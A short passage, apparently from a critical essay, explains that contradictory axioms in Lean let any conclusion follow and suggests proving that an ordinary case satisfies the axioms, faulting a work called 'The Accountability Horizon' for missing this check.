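Lean also accepts contradictory axioms, from which any conclusion follows. A modeller can guard against this by proving a second, much easier theorem that at least one ordinary case satisfies all the axioms. Anyone who had tried this with the man and the revolver would have found the problem in *The Accountability Horizon* before reaching the feedback loops.
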